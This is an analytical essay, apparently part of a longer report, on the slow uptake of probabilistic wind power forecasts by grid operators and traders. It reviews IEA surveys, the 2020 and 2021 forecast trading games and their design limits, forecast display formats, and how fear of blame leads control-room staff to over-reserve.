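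More recent sources describe slow and uneven progress. ESIG's *Probabilistic VRE Forecasting*, which introduces a user group for grid operators, says that some operators use probabilistic forecasts well and others don't use them at all. *Operational Forecasting Trends and Challenges* (Larson, 2024), a presentation from the American research institute EPRI, lists point forecasts as current practice and probabilistic forecasts as the future. *Forecasting for the Weather Driven Energy System* (Giebel and Möhrlen, 2025), in the IEA group's annual report for 2024, still calls the gap between academic knowledge and industry practice large.

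The newest survey comes from an Austrian workshop with 120 participants from more than 50 organisations. Tilg, Schicker and colleagues (2025), in *The IEA Wind TCP Task 51 Austria*, report that 85% were concerned about extreme weather and 56% named day-ahead forecasting as their main use. They also found gaps in knowledge and use of tools for extremes and uncertainty, but they give no percentage of users, so this result can't be compared with 2016.

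Finney, an energy consultant, gives a very different impression in *How ensemble forecasts enhance the energy sector*, writing that ensemble information is now so common that many people don't remember working without it. Both accounts could be right. A trader who glances at 50 ensemble members before making a deal uses ensemble information, but a survey about probabilistic power forecasts might not count that trader as a user.

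### What keeps people from using them

The IEA group stressed lack of knowledge more than any other obstacle. Fewer than 10% of the organisations in the early interviews employed a meteorologist or an engineer trained in atmospheric science. In the interviews, 61% also associated probabilistic forecasts with speculative behaviour and feared losses from it. That fear has some basis, since the teams that took more risk in the 2024 trading competition generally earned less. But an owner can also use a forecast distribution to reduce risk, by selling less when a large shortfall is likely.

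Software is another obstacle. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, point out that the energy management systems in control rooms accept only single values. An operator who buys a probabilistic forecast therefore cannot enter it into the system. Bessa and colleagues similarly attribute the mismatch between research and industry to the decision tools, not the forecasts. They add that the lack of standard products leads to mistrust. The IEA group began work in 2024 on an international standard for evaluating forecasts.

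Some operators may have understood probabilistic forecasts and decided that they weren't worth the trouble. The simulated savings in California were well under 1% of production costs, and new software and training cost money. The people who drew up these lists of obstacles also develop or promote probabilistic forecasts, so they naturally see low use as a problem of understanding.

### A trading game about a storm

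The IEA group worked with Nadine Fleischhut, a decision researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, to test whether probabilities change decisions. They built an online game in which the player trades the output of a 100 MW offshore wind farm on the day before a possible storm. The turbines shut down if the wind reaches about 25 m/s. The player can sell all of that output or half of it.

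| Amount sold | Farm shuts down | Farm keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −€5,000 | €5,000 |
| 50% | €0 | €2,500 |

If the chance of a shutdown is p, selling everything earns 5,000 − 10,000p on average and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500p. These are equal when p is one third, so a player should sell half if p is higher.

The payoffs make caution more attractive than a consistent market price would. The game assumes a day-ahead price of €50 per MWh (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020, *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative*). At that price, the €5,000 loss on a full sale implies that the player buys back 100 MWh at €100 each, while breaking even on a half sale implies buying back 50 MWh at only €50 each. If the buy-back price were €100 in both cases, the half sale would lose €2,500 in a shutdown, and a player should sell everything unless the chance of a shutdown exceeded 50%.

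Players faced 12 situations taken from real forecasts. In each, they made a choice after seeing three point forecasts of power and a single line for wind speed. They then saw nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for both power and wind speed, and could change their choice. The game was open to the public for six months in 2020, and the organisers advertised it at a workshop and in the IEA community.

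### What the players did

The published accounts differ on the number of players. Möhrlen and colleagues give 120, *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2020) gives 105, and *Games and other news from IEA Wind Task 36* (Giebel, Draxl and colleagues, 2021) gives 106.

With the quantiles, most players earned slightly more, made more correct decisions and took fewer risks. Giebel and colleagues say that the difference in income was not significant. The two best players earned €27,500 with the quantiles, and the best player without them earned €25,000, a gap that one better choice in 12 could explain.

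Players changed 18% of their decisions after seeing the quantiles, and 91% of players changed at least one. The second figure adds almost nothing to the first, because if every player had an independent 18% chance of changing each of 12 decisions, about 91% (1 − 0.82¹²) would change at least one.

The interquartile range of the players' final balances was about a third narrower with the quantiles. Möhrlen and colleagues suggest that people make more similar decisions when they can see the uncertainty, which would help an organisation whose staff work in shifts. But the payoffs could also explain the narrower range. A half sale earns €0 or €2,500, while a full sale loses or earns €5,000, so balances become more similar whenever players are more cautious, even if they disagree about when to be cautious.

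The design makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the probabilities. Every player saw the point forecasts first, so they were considering the same problem a second time when they got the quantiles. A control group that reconsidered the problem without new information would have shown how much a second look alone helps. But people often stick to a choice they have already made, as Möhrlen and colleagues point out, so the game may also have understated the benefit of the probabilities.

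The point forecast of wind speed was also a weak benchmark, because it was the average of the 75 ensemble members. If 30 members reach 27 m/s and the other 45 reach only 22 m/s, the average is 24 m/s, just below the shutdown threshold, although 40% of the members are above it. A player who trusted the average would sell everything and earn €1,000 on average, while selling half would earn €1,500. A real trader with a single detailed weather forecast might have seen the peak.

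### A second game, and the missing result on learning

A new game in 2021 fixed part of this. Each player made 20 decisions with point forecasts and 20 with probabilistic ones, for a wind farm in hilly terrain. The order of the two sets was random, as was the order of situations within each set. After every decision, players stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%, and learned the outcome and their earnings.

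In the 2021 webinar *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, which shares its title with the 2022 paper, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues compared the first 50 players of a later game with those of the 2020 game. They found a "similar tendency" in final balances and correct decisions, but gave no significance test. This is the closest thing to a replication, although the same group ran it and players could take part more than once. The later game was still open in 2022, and the group does not appear to have published full results.

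The group hoped that probabilistic forecasts would help people learn from feedback by letting them tell bad luck from a bad strategy. This remains a hypothesis, because no results on it have yet been published from either game. Twenty decisions may also be too few to measure the effect. If the chance of a shutdown is 20% and a player rightly sells everything, the player still loses €5,000 one time in five and may wrongly conclude that the decision was bad.

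### Fan charts, sets of lines and stated probabilities

Both games used fan charts, which show quantiles as bands around a central line. Many players of the 2020 game asked for a best guess inside the bands, or for wind speed and power together. Nobody wanted to decide from point forecasts of power alone. In one situation, players concluded from the narrow bands that no shutdown would occur and wrongly sold everything.

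A fan chart shows the chance of a shutdown poorly when the timing of the storm is uncertain. Suppose a fifth of the ensemble members cross 25 m/s only at 14:00, another fifth only at 15:00 and another fifth only at 16:00. The chance of a shutdown at some point in the afternoon is 60%, so the player should sell half. But at each hour only 20% of members are above the threshold, so the 70% quantile stays below it all afternoon and the chart makes a shutdown look fairly unlikely. A chart with one line per member would show that most lines cross the threshold, and stating the 60% probability would be simpler still.

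A forecast has to state precisely which event each probability refers to. An example storm warning in Möhrlen's tutorial gives a 10% chance of a 50% shutdown, a 15% chance of a 90% shutdown and a 90% chance of a 10% shutdown. If these mean "at least", a 90% shutdown can't be likelier than a 50% one. If they mean "exactly", the probabilities add up to 115%. Either way, an operator under pressure could not make sense of the warning.

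The IEA group hasn't tested these formats against each other. Möhrlen and colleagues list text, tables, weather maps and individual ensemble members as ideas for later experiments. In *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems*, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel (2022) advise marking what matters for the decision, showing the likely impact and supplying simple rules. This advice is sensible, but the games provide little direct evidence for it.

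### When staff are blamed for shortages

A control-room operator who fully understands a forecast may still have good reason to ignore it. An operator who holds too little reserve may have to explain a shortage to managers and the press, while hardly anyone notices 100 MW of unneeded reserve. The operator's incentives can therefore differ from customers' interests.

In the earlier reserve example, reserve cost £10 per MW and a shortfall cost £400 per MWh, so the best choice was to accept a 2.5% risk of running short. If staff give the cost of reserve only a tenth of its real weight, they accept a risk of 0.25%. With errors that have a standard deviation of 100 MW, they hold 281 MW of reserve instead of 196 MW.

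Suppose that tonight's forecast is unusually narrow, with a standard deviation of 50 MW instead of the usual 100 MW. Staff may suspect that it understates the uncertainty. The table shows how much reserve they would hold if they trusted it completely, and how much if they thought there was a 10% chance that 100 MW was still right.

| | Full trust | 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who weigh costs as customers do | 98 MW | 111 MW |
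| Staff who fear blame for a shortage | 140 MW | 197 MW |

The same small doubt adds 13 MW in the first case and 57 MW in the second, because people who accept very little risk care most about the cases in which the forecast is wrong. Staff who fear blame might not even go down to 197 MW. Keeping the usual 281 MW costs customers £840 more per hour, but the staff feel only a tenth of that cost and avoid having to defend a lower figure if something goes wrong. A long public record of the forecast's calibration might change their behaviour by reducing the doubt, but a better CRPS would not.

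Direct evidence that operators behave this way is scarce, because the published survey results don't cover blame. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski write that operators increasingly intervene outside the market to keep the system reliable, which could reflect fear of shortages but also growing uncertainty. California's staff chose the most cautious percentile on only 4% of days in 2025, so they didn't simply buy as much as they could. An organisation can also set a risk level in advance so that individuals don't have to make the decision, as Britain's operator intends to do.

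The games can't settle the question either. The IEA group deliberately left out the responsibility of a real job so that players would relax and learn, and a player who lost €5,000 of imaginary money didn't have to explain the loss to anyone. The organisers of the 2020 game saved no information about its players, so nobody knows how many had worked in a control room or on a trading desk. A more informative experiment would recruit working operators, tell half of them that a supervisor will review only their shortages, and compare how much reserve the two groups hold when given the same forecasts.
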